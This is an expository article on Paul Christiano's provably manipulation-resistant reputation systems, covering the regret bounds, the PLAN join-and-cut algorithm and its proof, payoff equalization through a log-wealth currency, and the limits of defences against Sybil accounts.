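# Christiano's provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems

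## The problem and the guarantee

A reputation system, such as the star ratings on shopping, travel and ride-hailing sites, collects reports about past dealings and uses them to advise people whom to deal with next. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist better known for his research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend), worked on such systems as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. He designed an algorithm for deciding whom to trust when most participants may be lying, and proved that any group of honest users who follow it will do nearly as well as if they had known each other from the start.

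The work exists in three versions. Christiano posted the first in November 2014. The second, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016), appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), and the third is a chapter of his dissertation, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017). The model below is from the 2014 version, which covers users who deal with each other on unequal terms; the dissertation leaves out this case.

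### Why review scores fail

An average rating is only as reliable as the reports behind it, and sellers have a strong incentive to buy favorable ones. The review site Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, up from 4.5 million the year before, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). Fakes made up 11% of all reviews submitted.

Singapore's regulator found that a man had sold fake reviews to about 100 businesses (AsiaOne, 2026, *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers*). He used generative AI to vary the style, work in local details and add small imperfections. He recruited people on Telegram to post the reviews and told them to avoid duplicates. If a platform deleted some of the reviews, he offered to replace up to 30% of the order.

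The people who post such reviews are often real customers with real accounts, so checking identities does not remove the problem. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes sellers who openly recruit reviewers on platforms like Facebook and pay them in free products or commissions.

Where accounts are free, an attacker can open fake ones himself instead of recruiting other people. Computer scientists call these fake accounts Sybils. Prost (2026) reviews two discouraging theoretical results on them in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, no system can prevent Sybil attacks except under unrealistic assumptions about the attacker's resources. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. Roughly, if a formula treats all accounts alike and gives none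 of them a head start, somebody can sometimes gain by adding fake ones.

Platforms mostly respond to manipulation by looking for suspicious signs, such as the wording of a review or the age of an account, and they keep their ranking rules secret so that manipulators cannot adapt to them. Christiano's dissertation calls this "security by obscurity" and cites Google executives who defended the secrecy of their ranking algorithms on these grounds. He saw this as an arms race, and saw no reason to expect the designers to win. The 2016 paper compares the situation to cryptography before it had a mathematical theory, when codes relied on assorted tricks and nobody could say how safe they were. A modern cipher stays secure even when the attacker knows exactly how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Christiano wanted a similar guarantee for reputation systems, one that holds even when the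 manipulators are numerous, coordinated and fully informed about the algorithm.

### Online learning and regret

He built it from online learning, the study of how to make a sequence of decisions with feedback after each and no assumption about how the feedback arises. "Online" here means that each decision must be made before the rest of the data arrive. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives the standard setting. In every round, a learner picks one of several options, collects its payoff, and then sees what the other options would have paid. The benchmark, OPT, is the total the learner would have earned by picking the same option in every round, using the option that turned out best overall. The regret is OPT minus the learner's actual total. With a good algorithm, the regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the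 payoffs are.

"Whatever the payoffs were" is a demanding condition. A learner fails to meet it by always choosing the option with the best record so far, roughly as a shopper does when sorting by average rating. Suppose there are two options, and in each round an opponent who knows this policy gives the current leader a payoff of 0 and the other option a payoff of 1. The learner never earns anything, while sticking with either option would have earned 1 in about half the rounds. Every rule without randomness has this weakness, because an opponent who knows the rule can predict the next choice and set its payoff to 0.

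An algorithm can avoid this problem by choosing at random. Under a method called exponential weights, the probability of choosing an option rises with its past payoffs but never reaches 1. If payoffs lie between 0 and h, and there are m options and n rounds, the expected regret per round is at most 2h√(ln m / n). With ten options, payoffs between 0 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.03. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) points out that an algorithm can keep its regret low without knowing the best option or the size of the regret.

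Online learning algorithms can already handle hostile payoffs, but not hostile reports. Suppose ten honest users each lose 1 in dealings with a merchant, while twenty paid accounts each report a gain of 1. The reported total is +10, so an algorithm that maximises the reported total will keep recommending the merchant. Christiano instead bounds the regret of the honest users alone, even though the algorithm never learns who they are.

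### The model

The 2014 model has N users and runs for T rounds. Each round goes like this:

1. Nature, the theorist's name for everything outside the users' control, proposes a pair of users.
2. Each of the two accepts or declines. They interact only if both accept.
3. If they interact, each receives a payoff somewhere between −ρ and ρ, and sees only their own. Otherwise both get 0.
4. Both report to the community what happened.

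Nature may pick the pairs and the payoffs in any way, with full knowledge of the past. For example, a merchant can serve customers well for a year and then begin to cheat.

The honest set, H, is any group of users who follow the protocol and report truthfully. Everyone outside H counts as a manipulator, who may report and act in any way, alone or together with others. The benchmark OPT(H) is what the members of H would have earned by always interacting with each other and never with anyone else. If p₀ and p₁ are the payoffs of the two parties, then

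OPT(H) = the sum of p₀ + p₁ over all rounds in which nature proposes two members of H.

H's actual earnings also include what its members gain or lose by interacting with outsiders, so H can exceed the benchmark if enough of those outsiders turn out to be beneficial partners.

The algorithm filters proposed interactions, so it can help a user decide whether to deal with a particular merchant but not which merchant to choose. If nature never brings two honest users together, the benchmark OPT(H) is zero, and the guarantee only limits what H can lose. In 2014, Christiano listed the recommendation problem among his open questions and remarked that it is often more useful than filtering.

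The model needs several further assumptions. Every message is broadcast to everybody. There is no trusted server, so each honest user runs a private copy of the same algorithm, the central planner, and the copies agree only while they receive the same reports. Identities are verifiable, so nobody can file a report in another person's name. Such impersonation happens in practice. The Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore found in *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025) that a car-care firm had posted fake reviews under the names of its own customers.

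The users also share a source of random numbers that no one can rig. They need it because the planner outputs a probability for each proposed pair, and both parties must turn that probability into the same yes-or-no decision. Finally, interactions happen one at a time, and all the reports arrive before the next pair meets. This is unrealistic for a large marketplace, as Christiano acknowledged. If many pairs interact at once, the regret of his protocol grows at least in proportion to their number.

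What remains is a condition on how the two payoffs relate. The theorem holds under any one of these:

- Users can pay each other, so that the party who did better can compensate the other.
- Only one party has anything at stake, as when a person decides whether to watch a film or try a restaurant. This is the collaborative filtering case, and films and restaurants then take the place of some of the users.
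- Any two honest users who agree to interact can expect equal payoffs beforehand, even if luck later favours one of them.

### The main theorem

Under these assumptions, Christiano proved in 2014 that for every honest set H,

expected payoff of H ≥ OPT(H) − O(ρ N^(1/3) T^(2/3)).

The O hides a constant factor that does not depend on ρ, N, T or H, and the expectation averages over the random draws.

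The bound is easier to interpret per person. Write k = T/N for the number of rounds per user. (Each round involves two people, so the average user is in 2k proposals.) Substituting T = kN turns the regret into O(ρ N k^(2/3)). If honest users make up a share α of the community there are αN of them, and dividing gives

average regret per honest user = O(ρ k^(2/3) / α).

The bound on regret per user does not depend on N, so it is the same for a community of a million as for a community of a thousand, provided that the honest share and the number of rounds per user are the same. The bound grows with k, but more slowly than k itself, so the bound on average regret per round falls towards zero, halving each time k increases eightfold.

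In this sense, as Christiano wrote in 2016, the system converges to optimal behaviour after "a constant number of interactions per user", even when a large majority of users are malicious. "Constant" means that the number does not depend on the size of the community, though it may still be very large. For k below 1 the theorem is vacuous, because the permitted regret is at least of the order of the most anyone could lose.

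Another limit is that the bound "per honest user" is only an average over the members of H, so an unlucky individual may do much worse. Applying the theorem to a set H with one member gives that person little protection, because α is then 1/N and the bound becomes O(ρ N k^(2/3)), the regret of the whole community.

### Every group at once

The guarantee holds for all possible sets H simultaneously, which is probably its most unusual feature. Christiano notes in the dissertation that the model contains no intrinsic notion of honesty. The proof assumes only that the members of H follow the protocol and report their own payoffs truthfully, so H could equally be a group of people with similar tastes.

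Suppose a film site has horror fans and musical fans, all of them truthful. To the horror fans, glowing reports about musicals are as misleading as paid reviews. A single average score would serve neither group well. We can take H to be the horror fans and the films they enjoy, and the theorem then compares their results with a policy of watching only those films. We can instead take H to be the musical fans and their films, and the same run of the algorithm satisfies that bound too. Nobody has to tell the system that there are two groups, or who belongs to which. The groups may overlap, and one may contain another.

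The bound per member weakens in proportion to 1/α, where α is the group's share of the community. It is fifty times weaker for a group that makes up a hundredth of the community than for one that makes up half. The guarantee still holds for very small minorities, but it is of little use to them unless they interact a great deal.

### The favour game

Christiano's motivating example illustrates the bound numerically. In each round, two random users meet, and one of them can do the other a favour. The helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 1 + ε on average, but the actual gain is either 0 or ρ. Who helps whom is decided at random after the two agree to deal with each other, so both have the same expected payoff when they agree.

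Cheating is easy because the benefit is erratic. A recipient who gets 0 cannot tell whether the helper shirked or the favour was real but produced no benefit. Repeated experience with the same partner would eventually show which was more likely, but users in a large community rarely meet the same partner twice. With a million users and 4,096 rounds per user, a given pair meets about 0.008 times on average. Users therefore have to rely on reports from strangers, who may be lying.

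Two honest users meet in a share α² of the kN rounds, and each such meeting creates a net gain of ε. The benchmark is therefore α²εkN in total, or αεk for each of the αN honest users. Subtracting the regret gives

average honest payoff ≥ αεk − O(ρ k^(2/3) / α).

If ρ = 4, ε = 1 and α = 1/2, a favour pays off half the time and half of the users are honest. With the hidden constant set to 1 for illustration, the right-hand side is k/2 − 8k^(2/3), which becomes positive when k^(1/3) exceeds 16, or after 4,096 rounds per user. Until then, a user has a better guarantee from refusing every proposal, which earns exactly 0.

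If the regret grew with the square root of k instead, the same calculation would give k/2 − 8k^(1/2) and a threshold of 256. The difference widens as one asks for more:

| Guaranteed share of the benchmark | Rounds per user, regret of order k^(2/3) | Rounds per user, regret of order k^(1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (break-even) | 4,096 | 256 |
| 50% | 32,768 | 1,024 |
| 90% | 4,096,000 | 25,600 |

The honest share matters even more. With the constant still at 1, the break-even point is (ρ / (α²ε))³, so it grows with the sixth power of 1/α. At α = 1/4 it is 262,144 rounds per user, and at α = 1/10 it is 64 million. The theorem holds even when manipulators are a large majority, but honest users in this game could wait a very long time to benefit. These are worst-case figures, and Christiano thought the protocol might well do better in practice. In 2014 he estimated that a square-root bound, together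 with a bound that ignores manipulators' dealings with each other, could cut the requirement in plausible cases from tens of thousands of interactions per user to hundreds.

### How much better could any algorithm do?

No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the square root in the worst case. Christiano proved that for every algorithm there are payoffs and a set H for which the regret is at least of order ρ√(NT), written Ω(ρ√(NT)). The proof uses payoffs that are pure noise and chooses H in hindsight, so that results due to luck look like evidence of quality.

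The dissertation gives the simplest form of the argument. One user takes part in every round, and the others take turns as partner, T/N rounds each. Every payoff is a fair coin toss between −ρ and ρ. Past tosses don't help predict the next one, so no algorithm can earn this user more than 0 in expectation. After the last round, let H consist of the user and all the partners whose tosses added up to a gain. About half the partners qualify, and each contributes something of order ρ√(T/N), the typical size of a sum of T/N random tosses. The benchmark is therefore of order N × ρ√(T/N) = ρ√(NT), and the expected regret is at least as large.

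With 100 partners, 100 rounds with each and payoffs of ±1, the tosses for a typical partner add up to about +8 or −8. About 50 partners finish with a positive total, so the benchmark is around 400. The algorithm's expected earnings are 0, and no algorithm could expect more from fair coin tosses. A guarantee that covers every H has to cover this one too, however artificial it is.

The 2014 proof shows that the result holds even without a single central user. In that proof the pairs are random, and Christiano splits the whole community into two groups. Half of the users go into the first group automatically. He then considers the others one by one and admits those whose payoffs with the existing members came out positive. This group has a benchmark of order √(NT) when payoffs are ±1. The remaining users have an expected benchmark of zero, because the selection did not depend on their payoffs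 with each other. The community as a whole earns nothing on average, so at least one of the two groups must fall short of its benchmark by the required amount.

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of k^(1/6), ignoring constants. This factor grows slowly and is only 4 at 4,096 rounds per user, but in the favour game such a factor can add a lot of waiting time. Christiano wrote in 2014 that the upper bound could probably come down to the square root, but the filtering bound in the dissertation still had the old exponents three years later.

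## How the algorithm learns whom to trust

### Why maximising the total fails

Christiano starts from an obvious approach in chapter 5 of the dissertation and finds two faults in it. The approach treats the whole community as a single learner. It marks every user and every merchant as in or out, lets two parties deal only if both are in, and uses online learning to do nearly as well as the best fixed marking. The first fault is that N participants have 2^N possible markings, far too many to search. The second is that, even with unlimited computing power, the guarantee would cover only the total payoff of all users, which paid reports can inflate.

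Suppose honest users gain 15 from good merchants and lose 10 to a bad one, while the bad merchant's paid accounts report a gain of 20 from dealing with him. Marking everyone as in gives a reported total of 15 − 10 + 20 = 25. Leaving out the bad merchant gives 15, leaving out the honest users gives 20, and leaving out the paid accounts gives 5. A learner that maximises the reported total therefore admits everyone, and the honest users get 5 when they could have had 15. A better way of maximising the total would not help them, because 25 is already the maximum.

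Christiano's learner proposes changes to the current pattern of dealings rather than a whole new pattern. He chose the changes so that nothing two outsiders report about each other affects whether a change would have helped H.

### Joining and cutting

The central planner's algorithm, PLAN, keeps a table P with a probability for every ordered pair of users. When nature proposes a and b, they interact with probability P_ab. Every entry starts at 1, so at first everybody deals with everybody. After each round a learning algorithm produces two more tables, J for "join" and C for "cut". J_ab is the strength with which P_ab should move towards 1, and C_ab the strength with which it should move towards 0. The planner then updates each entry:

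P ← (1 − J − C)P + J.

In other words, it adds J(1 − P) and subtracts CP.

The entries of J and C come from labellings of the users. A labelling picks out one candidate group, joins its members to each other and cuts them off from outsiders. PLAN applies each change at a quarter of full strength and also adds a small constant to J, the floor, which matters later in the proof. Suppose that every probability stands at 0.5 and the learner puts all its weight on a single group H. Ignoring the floor, one update does this:

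| First party | Second party | J | C | New P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in H | in H | 1/4 | 0 | 0.625 |
| in H | outsider | 0 | 1/4 | 0.375 |
| outsider | in H | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| outsider | outsider | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

After ten such updates, two members of H would interact with probability 0.97, and a member would interact with an outsider with probability 0.03.

This labelling cuts only the pairs in which the member of H comes first. A mirror-image labelling cuts those in which the member comes second, which is why the algorithm needs three labels instead of two. Christiano bounds H's earnings as first party and as second party separately, then adds the bounds. The sum counts each mixed pair once and each pair of honest users twice, because both of the honest users' payoffs go to H.

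Pairs of outsiders stay unchanged. In the merchant example, let H consist of the honest users and the good merchants, with all probabilities at 1. H's adjustment would have reduced the loss to the bad merchant from 10 to 7.5. The paid accounts would have reported their gain of 20 with or without the adjustment, so the false reports cancel out of the comparison.

The learner's predictions adjust P rather than directly deciding who interacts, which Christiano called the algorithm's most counterintuitive feature. A labelling can represent only one group. If labellings decided interactions directly on the film site, the learner could split its weight equally between horror fans and musical fans, but each group would then watch its preferred films only half the time. By adjusting P, the planner can cut horror fans off from musicals in some rounds and musical fans off from horror films in others,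 and P retains both changes. Christiano also tried learners that chose from a richer set of strategies, but could not get a guarantee for every group.

### Learning over groups without listing them

With three labels, a community of N members has 3^N possible labellings, or about 5 × 10^47 when N is 100. The exponential weights algorithm would achieve low regret by keeping a weight for each labelling, but no computer can keep that many. Finding the best labelling is NP-hard, even in hindsight.

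Christiano had found a way round this earlier the same year, in *Online Local Learning via Semidefinite Programming* (2014). The paper considers a learner that sees two items in each round, guesses a label for each, and receives a payoff that depends on both labels. The learner aims to do nearly as well as the best fixed labelling of all the items. The learning is "local" because each guess concerns only one pair, such as whether two documents belong to the same cluster. In PLAN the items are users. If a pair's payoff was p, joining the pair at full strength would have gained p(1 − P), and cutting it would have lost pP.

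Since only pairs matter, the learner can replace the list of labellings with a matrix X. Each entry of X gives the probability that user a has label i while user b has label j. For 100 users and three labels, X has 90,000 entries.

A table of pair probabilities can look reasonable without matching any actual distribution over labellings. With three users and two labels, at least two users must share a label, so at most two of the three pairs can differ, and the average probability that a pair differs is at most 2/3. A table that treats each pair separately could still have all three probabilities equal to 1. A learner that chose freely among such tables would have to solve about N² unrelated problems, and its regret would grow at least as fast as √(N²T).

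Christiano therefore requires X to be positive semidefinite, which means that it has no negative eigenvalues. Every genuine distribution meets this condition, because for any vector of weights w, wᵀXw is then the average of a square, which cannot be negative. In the example with three users, the condition lowers the highest possible average from 1 to 3/4. The true limit is 2/3, so some impossible tables remain. But the set is now small enough to learn over, and a semidefinite program can search it efficiently. Because the set also contains every genuine distribution, a learner that does nearly as well as the best matrix in it does nearly as well as the best labelling.

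### The log-determinant in place of entropy

A learner that simply picked the matrix with the best record would have the same weakness as a shopper who always follows the current leader. Christiano's learner instead picks the X that maximises

(ε/ρ) × (past payoff of X) + log det(X + I).

Here ε is the learning rate (in the previous section it was the gain from a favour), and I is the identity matrix. The second term, the regularizer, discourages strong commitments based on little evidence.

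For ordinary probability distributions, the usual regularizer is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is and leads to exponential weights. A positive semidefinite matrix X may not come from any distribution over labellings, and then there is no entropy to compute. But there are always normally distributed variables whose average products are the entries of X. Among all distributions with these averages, the normal one has the largest entropy, which is the logarithm of the determinant of X, apart from constants. Adding the identity matrix I to X keeps the logarithm finite when X has an eigenvalue of zero, as the matrix for a single fixed group does.

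Christiano shows that the log-determinant keeps the two properties that make entropy useful. Its range is only of order N, so enough evidence can always outweigh it. It is also strongly curved, so a single report of size ρ moves each entry of X by at most order ε. Together these properties give a regret of order √(NT) when the number of labels is fixed. An earlier method by Hazan, Kale and Shalev-Shwartz used a different kind of entropy and had regret of order √(N log N · T). In a reputation system, the extra logarithm would make the number of rounds each user needs grow with the size of the community.

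For L labels, Christiano's original bound was O(√(NL³T)). In *Label optimal regret bounds for online local learning*, Awasthi, Charikar and colleagues (2015) tightened this to O(√(NLT)) by analysing the same algorithm more carefully. The new bound is 3 times smaller when there are three labels. They also used a problem called planted clique to give evidence that no efficient algorithm can do much better as L grows. The problem starts with a network in which a coin toss decides whether any two points are connected. The task is to detect whether somebody has also picked a few points at random and connected all of them to each other. Most researchers believe that no efficient method can detect such a hidden clique if it is much smaller than the square root of the number of points.

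Awasthi and colleagues split a network's points into clusters, treat each cluster as an item and its points as the possible labels, and give the learner a reward of 1 whenever the two points it chooses are connected. In a purely random network, no learner can expect to win more than about half the rounds. If the network contains a planted clique, a labelling that picks the clique's members wins at least about 64% of rounds, so running a learner with low enough regret would reveal the clique. This barrier concerns the number of labels, and PLAN uses only three, so planted clique does not explain why PLAN's regret grows as T^(2/3) rather than √T.

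Liu, Moridomi and colleagues later used a generalised form of the regularizer to remove a logarithmic factor from the mistake bound for online matrix completion, the task of predicting entries of a partly known table one by one (*A generalised log-determinant regularizer for online semi-definite programming and its applications*, 2020).

### The proof in four steps

Fix any group H. Its adjustment serves only as a yardstick in the proof, and the planner never has to compute it.

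The first step uses the regret bound for online local learning, which implies that the planner's adjustments did nearly as well as any fixed adjustment would have, including H's. They fall short by at most the sum of two terms, one of order ρN/ε and the other proportional to ε times the sum of the squared payoffs.

The squares can be large because the planner observes a payoff only if the pair interacts. To compensate, it divides each observed payoff by the probability of interaction, so a gain of 1 at probability 0.1 counts as 10. This keeps the average correct but makes the squares larger. Christiano limits this growth by setting the floor on J at √ε, which keeps every probability in P at √ε or more. The second part is then at most of order ρ√ε·T.

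The second step is to show that P changes slowly. The regret bound compares the planner with adjustments to the previous round's P, but the next step requires adjustments to the current one. This difference is harmless if P barely changes between rounds. If J and C were constant, P would settle at J/(J + C), where joining and cutting balance. In practice, J and C drift by about ε per round, so the balance point drifts too, and P follows it.

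The floor is also needed to keep the balance point from moving too far in one round. If J and C are both 0.001, raising J by 0.009 moves the balance point from 0.5 to 0.91. If both are 0.1, the same increase moves it only to 0.52. Because J never falls below √ε, the balance point moves by at most about ε/√ε = √ε per round. P always moves part of the way towards the balance point, so its total movement is at most the balance point's total movement plus the initial distance between them. Christiano concludes that replacing the old P with the current one changes the total payoff by at most order ρ√ε·T.

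**Step 3: if H does badly, its adjustment would have helped.** Consider the rounds in which the first party belongs to H, and count only the first party's payoffs. H's adjustment keeps three quarters of what H earned in these rounds and adds a quarter of what its members would have earned by always interacting with each other. Leaving the floor aside,

gain from the adjustment = ¼ × (OPT(H) − earnings of H).

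If H fell 400 short of its benchmark, the adjustment would have gained 100. The floor prevents the planner from ever cutting a pair off completely, and it adds at most about ρ√ε·T to the shortfall.

**Step 4: so H cannot do badly.** The first two steps limit how much any fixed adjustment could have gained, and H's shortfall is about four times the gain from its own adjustment. Therefore

earnings of H ≥ OPT(H) − O(ρ√ε·T) − O(ρN/ε).

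The argument works for whichever H we fix at the start, so a single run of the algorithm satisfies the bound for every group.

A smaller learning rate ε reduces the first loss and increases the second. They are equal when √ε·T = N/ε, which gives ε = (N/T)^(2/3). Both losses are then of order ρN^(1/3)T^(2/3), the regret in the 2014 theorem. With 4,096 rounds per user, ε is 1/256 and the floor is 1/16, so even a pair with a terrible record would interact at least one time in sixteen. The planner doesn't have to know T in advance, because it can restart with a smaller ε each time the number of rounds doubles.

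### Playing the fixed point

In 2014 Christiano identified the slow change of P as the bottleneck of the analysis, and said the rest of the analysis would also need tightening before the result improved. The dissertation removes this bottleneck by using J/(J + C) directly as the probability of interaction, instead of keeping a table that trails behind this value.

If J = 0.3 and C = 0.1, for example, the value is 0.75. Joining would add 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 and cutting would subtract 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, so the proposed adjustment leaves the probability unchanged. This makes 0.75 a fixed point of the adjustment. (Blum and Mansour had used a similar idea to control another kind of regret.)

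The proof becomes much shorter. At the fixed point, the learner's own adjustments gain nothing because they change nothing. The regret bound then implies that no fixed adjustment could have gained much. H's adjustment, which this version applies at full strength, would have gained exactly H's shortfall, so the shortfall must be small. The proof doesn't need to show that anything changes slowly.

The planner still sees payoffs only from pairs that interact. To keep learning about the others, it mixes in a small probability η of interacting regardless of the fixed point. For payoffs between −1 and 1, Christiano proves that the regret of every H is at most

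O(ηT + N/η²).

The best choice is η = (N/T)^(1/3), which again gives regret of order N^(1/3)T^(2/3). Substituting √ε for η turns this bound into the 2014 one with ρ = 1.

The rate stays the same because the planner needs extra interactions to get its information. If it could also see what the refused pairs would have earned, it would not need those interactions, and the fixed-point argument would give a regret of order √(NT). That would match the lower bound, but neither version closes the gap. In the abstract of the 2016 conference paper, Christiano describes the guarantee in words and gives no rate.

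In the dissertation's conclusion, Christiano lists online local learning with partial feedback as an open problem and notes that solving it would improve the filtering bound. He saw no statistical obstacle, because a learner with unlimited computing power could treat each labelling as a separate expert. The open question is how to get the same result efficiently.

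## Unequal payoffs, false reports and fake accounts

PLAN takes one payoff per interaction, but a real interaction has two parties, who may gain unequal amounts and may lie about what they gained. In 2014 Christiano therefore added a reporting protocol around PLAN and a way to turn two payoffs into one.

### Two reports for every interaction

Suppose for now that two honest users who interact always receive the same payoff. When nature proposes a pair, each party gets the probability of interaction from their own copy of PLAN, uses the shared random numbers to turn it into a yes or no, and broadcasts the answer. If they interact, each also broadcasts a payoff. Every honest user then enters that payoff into their copy of PLAN if the two reports match, or −ρ, the worst possible payoff, if they differ. They also enter −ρ if either party broadcasts twice, reports a payoff outside the allowed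 range, or gives an answer that contradicts the random numbers.

Two honest users never trigger the penalty, because their copies of PLAN stay identical. If a merchant keeps the money and sends nothing, the buyer reports −1. The record is correct if the merchant also reports −1, and becomes −ρ if he reports +1. A manipulator can therefore make a transaction look worse than it was for an honest partner, but never better. The proof requires only that the records never overstate what H earned. Two manipulators can agree on any false figure, but reports between users outside H cancel out of PLAN's comparison.

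When users deal with films or restaurants, only the user reports, so there is nothing to match.

### Equalizing payoffs

Unequal payoffs would trigger the penalty even between honest users. Let ρ = 3, and suppose a favour gives the helper a payoff of −1 and the recipient a payoff of 3. If users can pay each other, whoever did better pays the other user half the difference. Here the recipient pays 2, so both end up with 1 and report 1.

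A dishonest partner can still cheat in a single round. If the helper claims to have lost 3, an honest recipient pays 3 instead of 2 and gains nothing. But the recipient then reports 0, so the planner has less reason to pair them again. If a recipient refuses to pay, the helper reports −1.

Without payments, the theorem requires some balance between giving and receiving. Christiano shows this with a case in which only Alice can do favours, and only for Bob. Suppose each favour lowers her payoff by 1 and raises his by 2. Over T rounds, the benchmark is T for the group {Alice, Bob} and 0 for the group {Alice}. If Alice helps in a share x of the rounds, she falls xT short of her benchmark, and the pair falls (1 − x)T short of theirs. At least one of these shortfalls is T/2 or more, so no rule can keep both small.

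This is why the 2014 theorem requires that two honest users expect equal payoffs before they interact. Christiano hoped to weaken this condition, for example by letting Alice give more to Bob as long as she receives more from others. If some users always have more to give than to receive, no system can serve every group fully. For that case, he suggested the more modest aim that no group should be able to make all its members better off by changing its internal policy or cutting itself off.

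### A currency based on log wealth

Even when users have equal expected payoffs, their results differ in any given round, and the planner needs a single figure. Christiano's solution is an internal currency that tracks favours. A user's wealth is high when the community owes them favours and low when they owe favours to the community.

Christiano first tried plain balances. In the example, the helper's balance would rise by 2 and the recipient's would fall by 2, so that payoff plus change in balance is 1 for both. Balances must stay above zero, or manipulators could take favours forever, but this limit lets manipulators drain honest users' currency. Suppose 100 honest users start with 10 units each. If ten manipulators each do fifty such favours and never ask for any in return, they end up with all 1,000 units. The honest users can no longer help each other, because none of them can pay.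 Understating one's own payoffs has the same effect and requires the manipulator to give up less. Issuing more currency would let honest users trade again, but it would also let manipulators run up large debts.

Christiano therefore equalizes payoff plus the change in the *logarithm* of wealth, multiplied by a constant. A user with little wealth gives up only a little in each round, because a small absolute change is then a large change in the logarithm. If the parties have wealth w₀ and w₁ and payoffs p₀ and p₁, both report the effective payoff

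(w₀p₀ + w₁p₁) / (w₀ + w₁).

This is an average of the two payoffs, weighted toward the wealthier party. The table below shows the results for the favour with payoffs −1 and 3. The last column assumes that nobody can lose more than a tenth of their wealth in one round.

| Helper's wealth | Recipient's wealth | Effective payoff | Wealth passed to the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.033 |
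| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.050 |
| 99 | 1 | −0.96 | 0.066 |

When a user who has already given a lot does a favour for one who has given little, the favour counts as worth nothing, or in the extreme case as a loss. PLAN then learns not to pair such users. No user's balance ever reaches zero, so the protocol never has to block two honest users for lack of funds.

The weights make no difference on average when both parties are honest. Suppose they have wealth 3 and 1 and are equally likely to be the helper. The effective payoff is 0 if the richer one helps and 2 if the poorer one does, which averages to 1, the true average payoff per person.

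The fixed supply of currency limits how much wealth honest users can end up with in place of real payoffs. Everybody starts with wealth 1 and the total never changes, so H can never hold more than N units, which limits the sum of its members' log wealth. If manipulators hoard currency and the honest users' wealth falls, the honest users have received real payoffs in exchange. Let δ be the largest share of their wealth that anyone can lose in a round. The currency then reduces H's total payoff by at most order ρN/δ + ρδT, where the second term comes from a small approximation error in each round. With δ = √(N/T), this is of order ρ√(NT), which is smaller than the planner's regret. At 4,096 rounds per user, it is about a quarter of that regret, ignoring constants.

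### What fake accounts can do

Verifiable identities stop a manipulator from filing reports in someone else's name, but not from opening more accounts of his own. The theorem limits the damage per account but not the number of accounts. Christiano says in the 2014 paper that the bounds "are not tight enough to discourage such an attack".

The regret ρN^(1/3)T^(2/3) shows how quickly the protection weakens. The figures below set the hidden constant to 1.

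| Situation | Accounts | Rounds | Permitted regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Sybils | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000ρ |
| 7,000 Sybils, same number of rounds | 8,000 | 1,000,000 | 200,000ρ |
| 7,000 Sybils that also fabricate rounds at the same rate | 8,000 | 8,000,000 | 800,000ρ |

Fabricated rounds do most of the harm. The Sybils only have to propose dealings with each other and report whatever they like, and the extra rounds raise the bound even though no honest user takes part in them. The original 1,000 users could earn at most 2,000,000ρ from their million rounds. With 19,000 Sybils fabricating rounds at the same rate, the permitted regret reaches that figure and the guarantee is empty. (The attacker may do less harm in practice, since these are upper bounds.)

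In 2014, Christiano hoped for a tighter bound that would remove this weakness by leaving out manipulators' interactions with each other. He goes further in the conclusion of his dissertation, claiming that for all its algorithms, the harm from malicious users depends on their number and not on how much data they submit. The dissertation's filtering theorem does not support this claim, because one of its two terms still grows with the total number of rounds, including those between two manipulators.

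As a remedy, he proposes that each new user pay a deposit large enough to cover any damage they might do. Before every interaction with an established user, the newcomer would have to put up at least ρ. Honest users could afford this because they would get the money back by behaving well, while an attacker could get it back only by becoming a useful member of the community. In the last row of the table, the Sybils add 700,000ρ to the permitted regret, or 100ρ each. The amount per account grows with the number of rounds, so a single fixed payment at entry would eventually be too small. The dissertation still lists entry fees as an open problem three years later.

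Deposits also exclude honest people who have little money. Some Sybil defences require computation instead, but honest users must then normally use it as fast as the attacker does. *Peace Through Superior Puzzling* describes an algorithm that avoids this. If the attacker uses computation at rate A and honest users join at rate J, the honest users together use it at a rate of order √(AJ) + J. For example, if the attacker uses 10,000 units a second and one honest user joins each second, the honest users together use only about 100 units a second, ignoring constants.

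### How other systems limit Sybils

Some recommendation systems give much stronger protection against Sybils, but under assumptions that Christiano wanted to avoid.

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, by Resnick and Sami, describes an influence limiter that makes each rater earn influence over a particular user's recommendations. Whenever someone rates an item, the system records how far the rating moved the prediction for that user. If the user later rates the same item, the system can check whether the earlier rating made the prediction better or worse. A rater can never do more harm than the good they have already done plus a small allowance of c/n. An attacker with up to n fake accounts can therefore do at most c total damage, over any number of items. With c = 1 and n = 10,000, each new account starts with an allowance of 0.0001.

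To provide this protection, the system ignores much of the information honest newcomers could contribute. It loses information of order log(n/c) per honest rater, and Resnick and Sami proved that no algorithm with the same protection can do better in the worst case. No useful recommender can therefore withstand an unlimited number of Sybils. Their bound on the harm an attacker can do also covers only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction, so an attacker might still do harm by misleading later raters or distorting later calculations.

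*DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, considers users who pick items that are either good or bad, such as news stories or shared files. DSybil increases a user's trust in other voters only when the voters the user already trusts are not helping enough, which makes trust harder for Sybils to collect. The number of bad recommendations is at most of order D log M, where D is the smallest number of honest users whose votes cover most of the good items and M is the largest number of Sybils voting on any one item. Raising M from 1 billion to 10 billion increases the bound by only a ninth.

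D is small when a few enthusiasts vote on nearly everything, as Yu and colleagues found on real sites. They tested DSybil on a year of data from the news site Digg. With 10 billion Sybil votes per item and an average of 1,239 honest ones, about 12% of recommendations were bad. The figure was 4% for users who had been on the system for a month before the attack began.

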